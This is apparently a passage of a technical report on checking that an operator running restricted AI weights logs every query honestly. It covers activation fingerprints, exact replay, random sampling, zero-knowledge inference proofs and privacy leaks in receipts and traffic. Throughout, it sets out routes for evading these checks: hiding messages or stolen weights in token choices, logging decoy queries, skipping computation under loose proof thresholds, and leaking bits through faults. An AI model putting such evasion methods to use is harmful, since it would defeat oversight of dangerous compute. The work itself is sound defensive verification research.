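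*DiFR* includes a more compact fingerprint, made by multiplying the internal values by a shared random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers. It detected four-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. TOPLOC's larger fingerprints would still take up only about 1.3 gigabytes for the 300,000 answers in the invented case, at 500 tokens each.

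An operator can get past both methods by writing the answer with a small model, running the restricted model once over the finished text and saving the valid fingerprints this produces. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the need for this pass removes the incentive to cheat, because the operator still has to run the right model, but they estimate that it is three to five times faster than generating the answer. In the invented case, an operator that gave 2,000 queries a day to a small model would free a dozen or so GPUs and still have most of them left after running these passes. Checking the tokens against the seed catches this, because a small model would often choose different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both the fingerprint and token checks where the stakes are highest.

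### Hidden messages in permitted answers

A tolerant check accepts either of two nearly tied tokens, so a dishonest operator can use software that chooses between them to encode a hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues studied this as a way of stealing weights. An attacker who controls the server hides the weights in ordinary answers, a few bits at a time, and an accomplice outside collects them.

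In their defence, a separate system logs every input, output and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample. If the check would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data. The sum over all positions limits how much any attacker could hide, whatever encoding they use. The team measured this limit with 500 prompts on four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it was below 0.5% of the information in the traffic. In their example, a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. They assume that the log is accurate, that the attacker cannot predict which entries the server will rerun, and that the weights cannot leave by any other route. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), reports that their alarm rule also flags harmless traffic and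 misses one kind of attack.

The hypothetical cluster produces about five million tokens a day, or roughly 20 megabytes of text, so the same 0.5% ceiling would allow about 100 kilobytes of hidden data a day. Stealing a restricted two-terabyte model at that rate would take tens of thousands of years. But 100 kilobytes is enough for about 50 answers of 500 tokens, so an operator could answer 50 forbidden questions a day and send the results to an accomplice at an approved laboratory, hidden inside answers that all pass the check.

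### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya's main objection to tolerant checks is that they can limit hidden messages but not eliminate them, whereas an exact check would leave no room for them in the model's arithmetic.

Engineers can write inference software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this but lost about 20% in speed, according to Cankaya, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek says its newer version adds very little overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have adopted the approach. The paper proposes a method with less overhead, in which the server generates text normally, recomputes it in batches of fixed shape, and goes back to correct any token that differs.

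Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse work from an earlier query with the same opening. *Vosti* (2026) varied all of these conditions and found that the special modes of vLLM and SGLang still produced differing scores. The paper's own system passed all 5,488 bit-by-bit comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, at a speed comparable to ordinary software when most of the work is generating text.

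Cankaya's own method leaves the inference software alone and records the conditions instead. GPU arithmetic looks random, he argues, mostly because nobody writes down what determined the order of the additions. He lists five things to record:

- the exact model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the rounded form that the server uses
- how the operator split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
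- the batch size at every step

Only the last one changes while the server runs. At two bytes per token, it would add about a kilobyte to each answer in the hypothetical log.

He tested this with unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When he fixed these conditions, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights rounded to integers, whose software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. For one of these models, this happened only when he switched off the newer of two software routines, so an agreement could forbid routines that add partial sums in arrival order.

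The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, its results for the feed-forward part of a layer exactly matched those of four GPU types (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the more complicated attention part, it matched all 71 million values that he compared at a length of 4,000 tokens. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. Most of the largest models have this design. Cankaya expects that covering them will need no new kinds of arithmetic. He has not tested chips from other manufacturers.

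Exact replay also shrinks the evidence to a 32-byte hash. The operator can hash the model's internal values at the last token, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the two match. The machine that reruns the model should not see the logged hash, because a compromised machine could copy it. In his design for rival states, Cankaya gives this machine only the inputs and leaves the comparison to a small trusted device.

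Exact replay can sometimes also expose unlogged work. If the operator adds a ninth query to a batch logged as eight, the rounding in the other eight usually changes and their hashes no longer match. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and that above about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model read its prompt. The content of the other queries in the batch never mattered, so the operator could run a logged query elsewhere and put a hidden one in its place. Software whose results don't depend on batch size removes this clue, and Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require software that preserves it.

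The five facts on Cankaya's list may not be enough in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list for exact replay, including the tokenizer version, the order of requests and the state of any reused computation. It treats the whole list as necessary for exact replay but not as a guarantee of it. Cankaya's list also leaves out the seed and the sampling settings, which the verifier needs to check the choice of tokens.

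### How many entries to check

Rerunning everything would be expensive, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the log. In Cankaya's example, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding an operator who misreports one entry in a thousand. He estimates that a few dozen ordinary processors could rerun that many conversations in a day for a model using 100 billion parameters per token, even while imitating a GPU's rounding.

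In the invented case, if 1% of the 300,000 entries are false, a verifier that checks 300 entries has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. But 1% of this log is 3,000 entries, and an operator who wants to ask something dangerous may need far fewer.

Suppose instead that the operator ran 30 forbidden queries and logged each under an invented question and answer. The table shows how many checks the verifier needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. It assumes that checking a false entry always detects it, that all 64 GPUs are busy generating answers, and that checking is three to five times faster than generating.

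| False entries | Share of the log | Checks needed | GPUs busy checking all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 300 | far less than one |
| 300 | 0.1% | 3,000 | far less than one |
| 30 | 0.01% | 28,500 | one or two |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 285,000 | 12 to 20 |

The last two rows need a correction because the formula treats each check as a fresh draw from the whole log, which is accurate only when the sample is a small part of the log. For a single false entry, the formula gives about 900,000 checks, three times the number of entries, but the verifier needs to open only 95% of the entries.

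Deterrence may require less than a 95% chance of detection. Cankaya's design assumes an operator who cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, and such an operator should refrain when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. About 6,900 checks would give an even chance of finding at least one of the 30 false entries. Even with only 300 checks a month, an operator who hid 30 queries every month would run about a 30% risk of being caught over a year. But this cumulative risk may not help much if one answer is enough to do the damage.

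Checking large samples also creates the false-alarm problem that content classifiers have. If a tolerant check wrongly fails 1% of honest answers, 28,500 checks would produce about 285 false alarms and, on average, three correct ones. The verifier could raise the threshold, but would then miss more of the subtler substitutions. Exact replay largely avoids this trade-off because an honest answer should pass every time unless the log names the wrong software version or the hardware fails.

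### What a match proves

A match shows that the restricted weights could have produced the logged answer from the logged question and seed. If the verifier reproduced the internal values bit for bit, the match also shows that the answer is consistent with the declared type of GPU and software. It does not show that the calculation ran on the declared cluster, because the same equipment elsewhere would give the same result.

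A matching rerun also doesn't show that the query was approved, since a forbidden query that was logged accurately will match too. The verifier can screen the text of each entry it reruns for approval, but the operator can prepare for that. Instead of inventing the 30 false answers, it could send 30 routine questions about enzymes to the restricted model and log the real answers. All 30 entries would then pass both the rerun and the screening, and the extra work would be about 0.01% of the month's computing. The forbidden queries would have no entries, so even rerunning the whole log would not find them.

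## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in the hardware?

To check a logged answer by rerunning the model, the verifier needs a machine that holds the restricted weights and that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator instead runs the model on its own machines and produces a file proving that the committed weights give the logged answer to the logged question. The verifier can check this file on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights, and doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or their manufacturer.

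These proofs used to be practical only for small models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took around 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*). FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on a model with 400 billion parameters.

### From the weights to the proof

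The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. The commitment fixes one exact set of weights but does not show which model they belong to, so an operator could commit to a small model and correctly prove that every answer came from it. The model owner therefore has to make or confirm the commitment. If the owner is also the operator, the verifier could test the committed model to check whether it performs as well as the restricted one should.

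The operator then runs the query and keeps the trace, the list of intermediate values the model computed on the way to the answer. It must then convince the verifier that every step in the trace is correct. This is useful only if it takes the verifier less time than running the model, which is possible because checking a calculation can be much quicker than doing it.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the weights *W* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input *X* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the operator claims that their product *Y* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and adds the first column of *X* to ten times the second, which gives 65 and 87. Multiplying *W* by these gives 239 and 543. Adding the first column of *Y* to ten times the second gives the same two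 numbers, so the claim passes. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 48 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes 64 billion.

Proof systems use more elaborate checks built on the same idea. The simple check would reveal the weights to the verifier. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator reveals only a few random combinations of the committed values. It mixes random numbers into the data before committing, so these combinations reveal nothing about the original data. For steps that are not multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, the parties agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the operator proves that every pair in the trace appears in the table.

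The operator must not know the random numbers before it commits to the trace, or it could tailor a false trace to them. The verifier could pick them in a live exchange, but to avoid one for every query, the operator instead computes them as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. If the numbers would expose a false trace, the operator can change a detail and try again, so designers make the chance of passing on any one attempt small enough that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail.

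Finally, the verifier runs a program that takes the commitment, question, answer and proof, and accepts or rejects. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that anyone can do this at any later time without the weights.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

These proofs use whole numbers and represent each one only by its remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime were 7, 10 and 3 would count as equal, and an operator could substitute one for the other. The system therefore also has to prove that every value stays below the prime. Solberg's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of that.

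A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. Floating-point rounding can vary in ordinary inference, so most systems replace the model with an integer version that uses fixed rounding. The integer version behaves slightly differently. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one sample and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg.

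An operator who answers with the ordinary model but proves the integer one will therefore fail many checks even when it is honest. A model's own text is more predictable than Wikipedia, but even if it produced a tenth as many mismatches, nearly every honest 500-token answer would contain at least one. The operator must either serve the integer version or have the verifier tolerate differences, as in recomputation.

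### FlashProve

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several universities and cryptography firms, reports a test of FlashProve on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. The model's weights were rounded to four bits each. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so the prover has to handle only those. The prover reads the weights from main memory one portion at a time, so it needs one H100 GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

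*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures. The prover handles about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest it accepts, is 18.78 megabytes. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

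FlashProve's speed depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests but 17 for a single request. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. If the machines were comparable, FlashProve is several thousand times faster on the batch.

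Proving inference cryptographically still takes far more computation than ordinary inference. *FlashProve-Next* reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM took to read a prompt when running Maverick on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Writing is perhaps three to five times slower than reading, so proving an answer might take 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as writing it.

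By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token of a reply, although news reports describe it as covering the whole reply. Solberg explains that the proof takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that one further token is the model's most likely continuation. The speed of 110 tokens a second refers to tokens in the window, so one H100 proves about one answer token every nine seconds.

FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but with a looser test than whether each token was the most likely. This setting suits a log better, but a looser test gives an operator more room to hide a message in its choice of tokens. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so the operator cannot prove that it used the seed it logged. A reply that has been cut short still passes as a complete one, so an operator could log only the harmless opening of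 an answer.

The verifier no longer has to trust the chip vendor but must trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build the system, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof-checking program has a slow version in Lean and a fast one in C++. The team proved that the slow version accepts only statements that the security theorem covers, and the fast version agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

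Nobody has formally verified the prover. This matters less for catching cheating, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but a fault could leak the weights. An operator would therefore want to examine the prover's code as closely as the verifying party examines the verifier's code.

Anthropic hopes such proofs could "contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", meaning rules that slow the development of the most powerful AI. Razzaq lists uses such as letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving a model and enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and nobody has yet shown it working on contexts as long as those of current commercial models.

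### Sable covers whole answers but leaks the weights

Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, proves more about each answer. One proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random sampling from a seed the server did not choose. An operator using Sable could not cut an answer short or hide a message in the choice of tokens.

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell workstation GPUs to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and 398 seconds to prove a 16,384-token run. Solberg puts the cost of the shorter proof at 6.4 cents and calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model.

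That integer model is less faithful than FlashProve's. Its most likely token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions. But on two benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic, integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the differences may matter little to users.

For restricted weights, the bigger drawback is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some values from the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. In the invented case, the operator would reach that number after two days. Solberg recommends the system for open models and for auditors who can handle large proofs, about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. The additional layers that would hide the values and shrink the proof are unfinished.

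### Proving the arithmetic that the server really used

*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Liang Song, is a separate project from Anthropic's, despite its name. It is designed to let providers keep their normal floating-point software. While the server runs, it records values at the boundaries between blocks of the calculation, and a background program later commits to them and proves a random sample of the blocks. The proof recomputes each sampled block from the server's recorded values and accepts the result if it lies within a calculated rounding error. Because every check starts from recorded values, errors cannot build up from one block to the next. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of the main type failed.

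A sample shows only that the wrong part of the calculation is probably below some threshold, which is one half at the default setting. A provider can skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of its tokens, and the proof will still pass.

Song chose the setting to catch commercial cheating. A provider who sends a request to a smaller model gets every block wrong, and one who rounds all the weights more coarsely gets nearly all of them wrong, so a threshold of one half catches both. Catching smaller changes takes more samples. Song requires the chance that every sample misses the wrong blocks to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁵, because the provider may secretly retry up to 2⁶⁴ times and the overall risk must stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. The system draws three sets of samples, and the numbers are as follows.

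| Share of wrong computation or tokens that can pass | Samples in total | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

If an outside party supplies the random numbers after the provider commits, the provider cannot retry as freely. Song's version for this case uses 153 samples at the default threshold, though it also accepts a higher overall risk. A verifier checking a known operator could easily supply the numbers.

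The default setting would be far too loose for the invented case. An operator who skipped nearly half of the work on every answer could free close to half of the GPU time for unlogged queries. The operator could also replace nearly half of the tokens in a 500-token answer, enough for a forbidden answer of more than 200 tokens. By comparison, the tolerant checks that Rinberg and colleagues tested left less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. Even at the strictest setting in the table, an operator could replace almost 50 of the 500 tokens.

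Some tricks get around the threshold. A provider could set the earlier part of the conversation to zero at one layer, so that the later layers calculate correctly from false values. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% of the computation counts as wrong. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers. Song excludes the trick as exotic because a provider would have to design it specifically to defeat the proof system. That exclusion is reasonable for a company trying to cut its bills, but a state with restricted weights might well make the effort.

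The system is also at an early stage. Song's fullest proof with the 153 samples was for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song ran only reduced versions of the test on larger models. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but Song has not yet completed the argument that the newest version hides the weights.

### Proving only some of the answers

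The operator can also save money by proving only some of its answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends queries that look like any other user's and then demands proofs for them. For every query, the server commits to the scores it gave the possible next tokens. For an audited query, it must also prove how far these scores are from those of a full-precision version of the model that followed the same choices. Rounding produces small, predictable distances, while a substituted model produces larger ones. The prototype slowed the server by about 1%.

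In one example, a provider cheats on 10% of queries, and each test catches a false answer 1% of the time, with no false positives. Each audit therefore has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating, and the sampling formula for recomputation gives a 95% chance of exposing it after about 3,000 audits.

The 10% figure depends on an assumption about the provider's motive. Guo and colleagues consider a provider who cheats to save money and gains nothing from cheating rarely, and they exclude attacks that cost more than honest service. An operator holding restricted weights may want only 30 forbidden answers among 300,000, a thousandth of the 10% rate. With the same weak test, the auditor would need about three million queries, ten times as many as the three laboratories send in a month. It would also have to send them through a laboratory's account, because the operator would notice a fourth customer.

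Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check inside the model. The server commits to the output of every neuron. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks that its output *a*ⱼ follows from those of the neurons that feed it:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the function the model applies to the sum. The client then moves to one of those feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. An earlier version of the test checked single neurons anywhere in the model, but a wrong model's values usually went visibly wrong only in the later layers, so a random check could easily miss the errors. Following a path also links the answer to the question, which the operator cannot change.

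Producing such evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every model that behaved very differently from the declared one, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. The evidence that forging is hard comes only from those experiments, not from a mathematical proof. The guarantee also covers only models that behave substantially differently from the declared one, so a slightly rounded copy might pass. Each check reveals some of the weights and activations to the client, so the method in its present form would suit restricted weights only if the checks ran on a machine that both sides trusted. In that case, the verifier could recompute the answers instead.

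### Two budgets

If a provider with 200,000 GPUs set aside 100 of them for FlashProve, those 100 running full batches would produce more than 900,000 proofs a day and use up the commitment in about 17 days. Checking the proofs as they arrived would take about 220 processor cores. If the verifier chose the requests at random after the provider had committed to all of them, and every proof passed, it could be 95% confident that no more than about three requests in a million were false. At a billion requests a day, that would still allow about 3,000 false ones daily.

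The invented cluster handles far fewer queries, so its operator might be able to prove all of them. The table shows how many H100s this would take for 10,000 queries a day with 500-token answers, if each question and answer together fit into FlashProve's window. The rows with one proof per answer assume that checking all of an answer's tokens takes about as much computation as checking one, since the proof covers the whole window either way.

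| What the operator proves | GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| One proof per answer, model like Maverick, batches of 24 | 2 |
| The same, one request at a time | 7 |
| One proof per answer, model using 100 billion parameters per token, batches of 24 | about 7 |
| A separate proof for each token, model like Maverick | about 540 |
| One proof per answer, if ordinary queries already keep all 64 GPUs busy | 900 to 2,000 |

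With short questions and a model like Maverick, complete coverage would use about 3% of the cluster. Over 30 days, the proofs would take up 5.6 terabytes, compared with about 300 megabytes for the receipts. Three processor cores would be enough for the verifier to check the proofs as they arrived.

The last row is much higher because a model like Maverick would leave most of the 64 GPUs idle at this volume. Keeping them busy would take a much larger model or much longer queries, and either would increase the compute needed for each proof. In that case, an operator who could spare six GPUs would prove roughly 900 to 2,000 of the month's 300,000 answers. That would almost certainly expose an operator who falsified 1% of the log, but one who falsified 30 entries would have less than a one-in-five chance of being caught.

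The operator can also overstate how much computing the proofs need. If it proved requests in batches on two GPUs but claimed to prove them one at a time on seven, it would have five GPUs free for unlogged queries. The proofs would be the same either way, so the verifier would need a separate measurement of how the GPUs spent their time.

### What no proof can cover

Song notes that a separate commitment can cover a classifier, so an operator could log one proof that the classifier approved the query and another that the restricted weights produced the answer. Neither result would then depend on trusting the enclave, although the classifier would still misclassify some queries.

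A proof cannot show that the log is complete, because a forbidden run does not change the trace of a permitted one. To show that no forbidden run happened, the operator would have to prove something about every chip that might hold a copy of the weights. Regulators could use FlashProve to ensure that a provider serves only approved models if something else prevented answers from leaving the data centre without a proof. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) likewise pairs zero-knowledge proofs with measures to account for undeclared computation.

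## What do the records reveal to an outside verifier, and what do they hide?

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights, but the rest of the record may still reveal who sent each query, when, and how long the answer was. The parties have to negotiate how much of this the verifier sees, because details that help it catch a violation may also help it learn a secret.

In the invented case, at about half past twelve on day 12, one of the three approved laboratories asks the restricted model how stable a certain enzyme is at 65 °C. The model writes 500 tokens, and the query becomes entry 115,200 in the log. The operator could give the verifier only hashes, or hashes with metadata such as time and length. It could also let an isolated computer open a sample of the text and release an agreed result for each entry, or provide a single signed yes or no for the whole month.

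| The verifier learns about | Hashes only | Hashes with metadata | Sample opened in isolation | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Nothing | Which laboratory, if its signature is attached | Whether the rule allowed the sender | That the check found no unapproved sender |
| The query | Nothing, if the hash includes a secret random value | Its time | Whether the rule allowed it | That the check found no forbidden query |
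| The answer | Nothing, on the same condition | Its rough length | Whether a rerun matched it | That the reruns matched |
| The model | Its hash, if the record includes one | Its hash and rough size | Whether the registered weights gave the answer | That the registered weights passed |
| The volume of use | Number of entries | Entries per laboratory per hour | Number of entries | Nothing |

If the verifier samples 300 entries a month, this query has a one in 1,000 chance of being among them.

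### Guessable hashes

Hashes can hide what kind of traffic they cover, as well as the queries themselves. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables hash groups of packets without interpreting them, so one hash might cover the end of an answer, part of an administrator's login session and the start of a file. The verifier could not ask for a particular log entry, because it would not know which hashes cover it. The operator can supply an index that labels the hashes, and an isolated computer can check the labels when it opens the data.

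A receipt, by contrast, has a separate hash for each query, so the verifier can test guesses against it. If the laboratory had to use the template with 200 enzymes and 50 temperatures, the verifier would have only 10,000 hashes to compare with entry 115,200. It would also need the exact format in which the software stores a query, which it will know if it has read the source code. On the cloud server that Tsyrulnikov used for speed tests, hashing a kilobyte took just under a millionth of a second. Hashing the whole list would take about a hundredth of a second, and the verifier could then use the hashes to identify every query of this type in the log. A billion guesses would take about a quarter of an hour.

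Free text is harder to guess, but a plain hash still reveals repeated queries. If a laboratory asks the same question 400 times, or two laboratories ask the same question, the hashes match.

The random value *r* in a commitment, often called a salt, keeps the verifier from finding a query by guessing. With a 16-byte salt, the verifier would have to try 2¹²⁸ values of *r* for every guess. Each entry needs a new salt, and the question and answer need separate ones so that the operator can open one without exposing the other. At 16 bytes each, the salts for 300,000 entries take up about 10 megabytes. The operator has to store the salts, because it cannot open an entry without them, and has to keep them secret. *FlashProve-Next*, which salts its commitments, warns that leaked salts would let anyone test guesses offline.

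Tsyrulnikov's draft receipt format does not salt the request hash. The March version warns that someone could recover a simple input, such as a yes-or-no question, from its hash, but leaves each operator to consider the risk. The July version still uses a plain hash and has no field for a salt. The optional nonce doesn't help, because it sits in a separate field that anyone holding the receipt can read. A laboratory could get around this by adding a secret random string to the request itself, and the enclave could do the same with the answer. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of calls to AI services, has the same weakness when the client sends no random number, which it strongly encourages but does not require, for compatibility with older software.

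A verifier that can match every log entry to its own copy of the approved list also learns exactly what each laboratory asked. To hide the queries, the enclave could record a salted hash of each query and a note that it is on the list. The verifier could then no longer look up the entries itself, so it would have to trust the enclave's check, test a sample, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof that each query is on the list.

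### What leaks without any text

A verifier who sees the time of every query can tell when each laboratory works and when it starts something large. The sequence numbers in the receipts also let each laboratory estimate how many queries the others send. Suppose a laboratory's receipts from one machine are numbered 20,000 in the morning and 20,400 in the evening. If it sent 100 queries in between, the others must have sent about 300. For this reason, *FlashProve-Next* gives clients random numbers instead of a counter. The hypothetical operator could give the laboratories random identifiers and show the numbered receipts only to the verifier.

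Packet sizes can reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation. Encryption hides a packet's contents but hardly changes its length, and chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the size and arrival time of every packet. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier trained on this data distinguished the money laundering questions from the others almost perfectly.

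They also estimated how the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm. The invented cluster handles 10,000 queries a day, so an eavesdropper would detect a topic that comes up once a day about once every five to 20 days. The false-alarm result is less certain because the test used at most 11,716 background questions. Finding no false alarms among that many is still compatible with two or three a day at this volume.

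McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The two also worked with providers on initial countermeasures. If a laboratory can wait for the complete answer, it is simpler to have the enclave send it in one piece, padded to a standard length.

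A verifier with devices on the cables is in the same position as McDonald and Bar Or's eavesdropper. Cankaya's devices therefore send out no sizes or timestamps. Even the last digits of a timestamp could also carry a hidden message. The timing of the hashes could still reveal the timing of the traffic, so the operator passes them through its own equipment, which can release them in batches or at random times. An optical splitter sends a copy back to the verifier's device so the verifier can check that the operator changed nothing.

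Receipts also reveal facts about the model and its answers. Tsyrulnikov's format requires the peak memory, which suggests the model's size, and the running time, which suggests the answer's length to anyone who knows roughly how fast the model generates text. Software can hide these facts by recording meaningless values (for example, the sample receipt in the March draft gives the peak memory as zero). A change in the model hash shows when the operator updated the model.

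Most cryptographic proof systems hide the weights but need the number of layers and other parts of the structure to be public, because these determine the equations to prove. *FlashProve-Next* is meant to hide the structure too, but its present version still makes the approximate dimensions of ordinary models public. Power and temperature readings can also reveal information about a model and its use. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which an AI inspector used them to judge whether a machine was training or running a model, and how large the model was.

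The laboratories may also want to hide their queries from the operator. An enclave encrypts its memory, but the operator can still observe which parts of memory the software reads. *OTRO* shows that these reads expose information about the prompt while the software splits it into tokens, because each word makes the software read particular entries in a table. Its defence hides the pattern of reads but cannot hide the length of the prompt, so it groups requests of similar length together.

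### Hiding who asked

The sender of a query can stay anonymous even though the enclave checks that the rule allows the query. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such an arrangement. The user's phone first gets anonymous credentials, which show that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. The phone then connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.

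A server can undermine this by giving one user a key that nobody else has, which lets it recognise everything that user sends. Trail of Bits' audit report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two ways that changing keys could identify users. The firm rated both as medium severity, and Meta at least partly fixed both.

Anonymity would help less in the invented case, because with only three laboratories the verifier could often guess who sent a query from its topic or the time of day it was sent. Anonymity would also prevent the verifier from checking whether a laboratory had sent far more queries than its registered project needed.

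### Opening a sample without releasing it

A program has to read entry 115,200 to check whether the rule allowed it. In Cankaya's design, this happens inside the operator's data centre, on at least three sets of computers with no connection to the outside. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each set opens the text, checks it against the hash, reruns the model and screens the query. Nothing leaves unless the results agree. By default, the verifier gets back only the hashes it asked about, which means those entries passed. If there is a violation, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

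This arrangement reveals very little about an honest operator as long as the verifier cannot freely choose the screening program. If a hostile verifier were allowed to rescreen old records with newer software, it could supply a program that fails every query mentioning a certain enzyme and learn from the failures which laboratory is studying it. Both sides therefore have to approve each program, and Cankaya suggests that a small trusted device check for both signatures before it runs.

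The parties also need to limit the total number of answers. The 80-bit cap on Rowstron's AI auditor applies only to a single session of 40 questions. If a verifier could open unlimited sessions, it could extract a 256-bit key in seven of them by asking true-or-false questions that each reveal one bit.

The verifier's computer could leak information by deliberately producing a wrong result, so that the comparison fails and nothing comes out. Cankaya counts this as one leaked bit per fault and proposes that the parties agree on a number of faults beyond which they investigate. The leak can be larger if the verifier sees which checks failed. Suppose it samples 300 entries a month, receives each result separately, and is allowed up to three faults. There are about 4.5 million possible patterns of faults, so the pattern could carry 22 bits a month, enough to leak a 256-bit key within a year. If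 the computers released only the number of faults at the end of the month, the leak would be at most two bits a month.

Failures can also leak information about the model when the operator is honest. *FlashProve-Next* considers a system in which rounding occasionally prevents an honest operator from producing a proof. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure reveals something about them. If one request in a million fails, an attacker can learn something reliable by sending about a million requests, which would take three and a half months at the hypothetical cluster's volume. The proposed defence is to set the rounding tolerance so that an honest calculation never fails.

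### A bare verdict

Nuclear weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem, because measuring a warhead closely enough to confirm that it is genuine can reveal its design. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses a warhead's radiation measurements on simple, inspectable hardware and shows inspectors only "go" or "no go". An equivalent for restricted weights would check all 300,000 entries and release only a signed pass or fail.

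The signature has to tie the verdict to particular data, or the operator could reuse an old verdict. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one way to do this for several parties who feed private inputs to a shared model. The system signs a hash of each input, then signs another hash that combines these signatures with the instructions, the model and the answer. A second model judges whether the answer leaks any of the private inputs, and the system signs that verdict together with the answer. As written, the hash of each input contains no salt, so someone could guess short inputs from their hashes.

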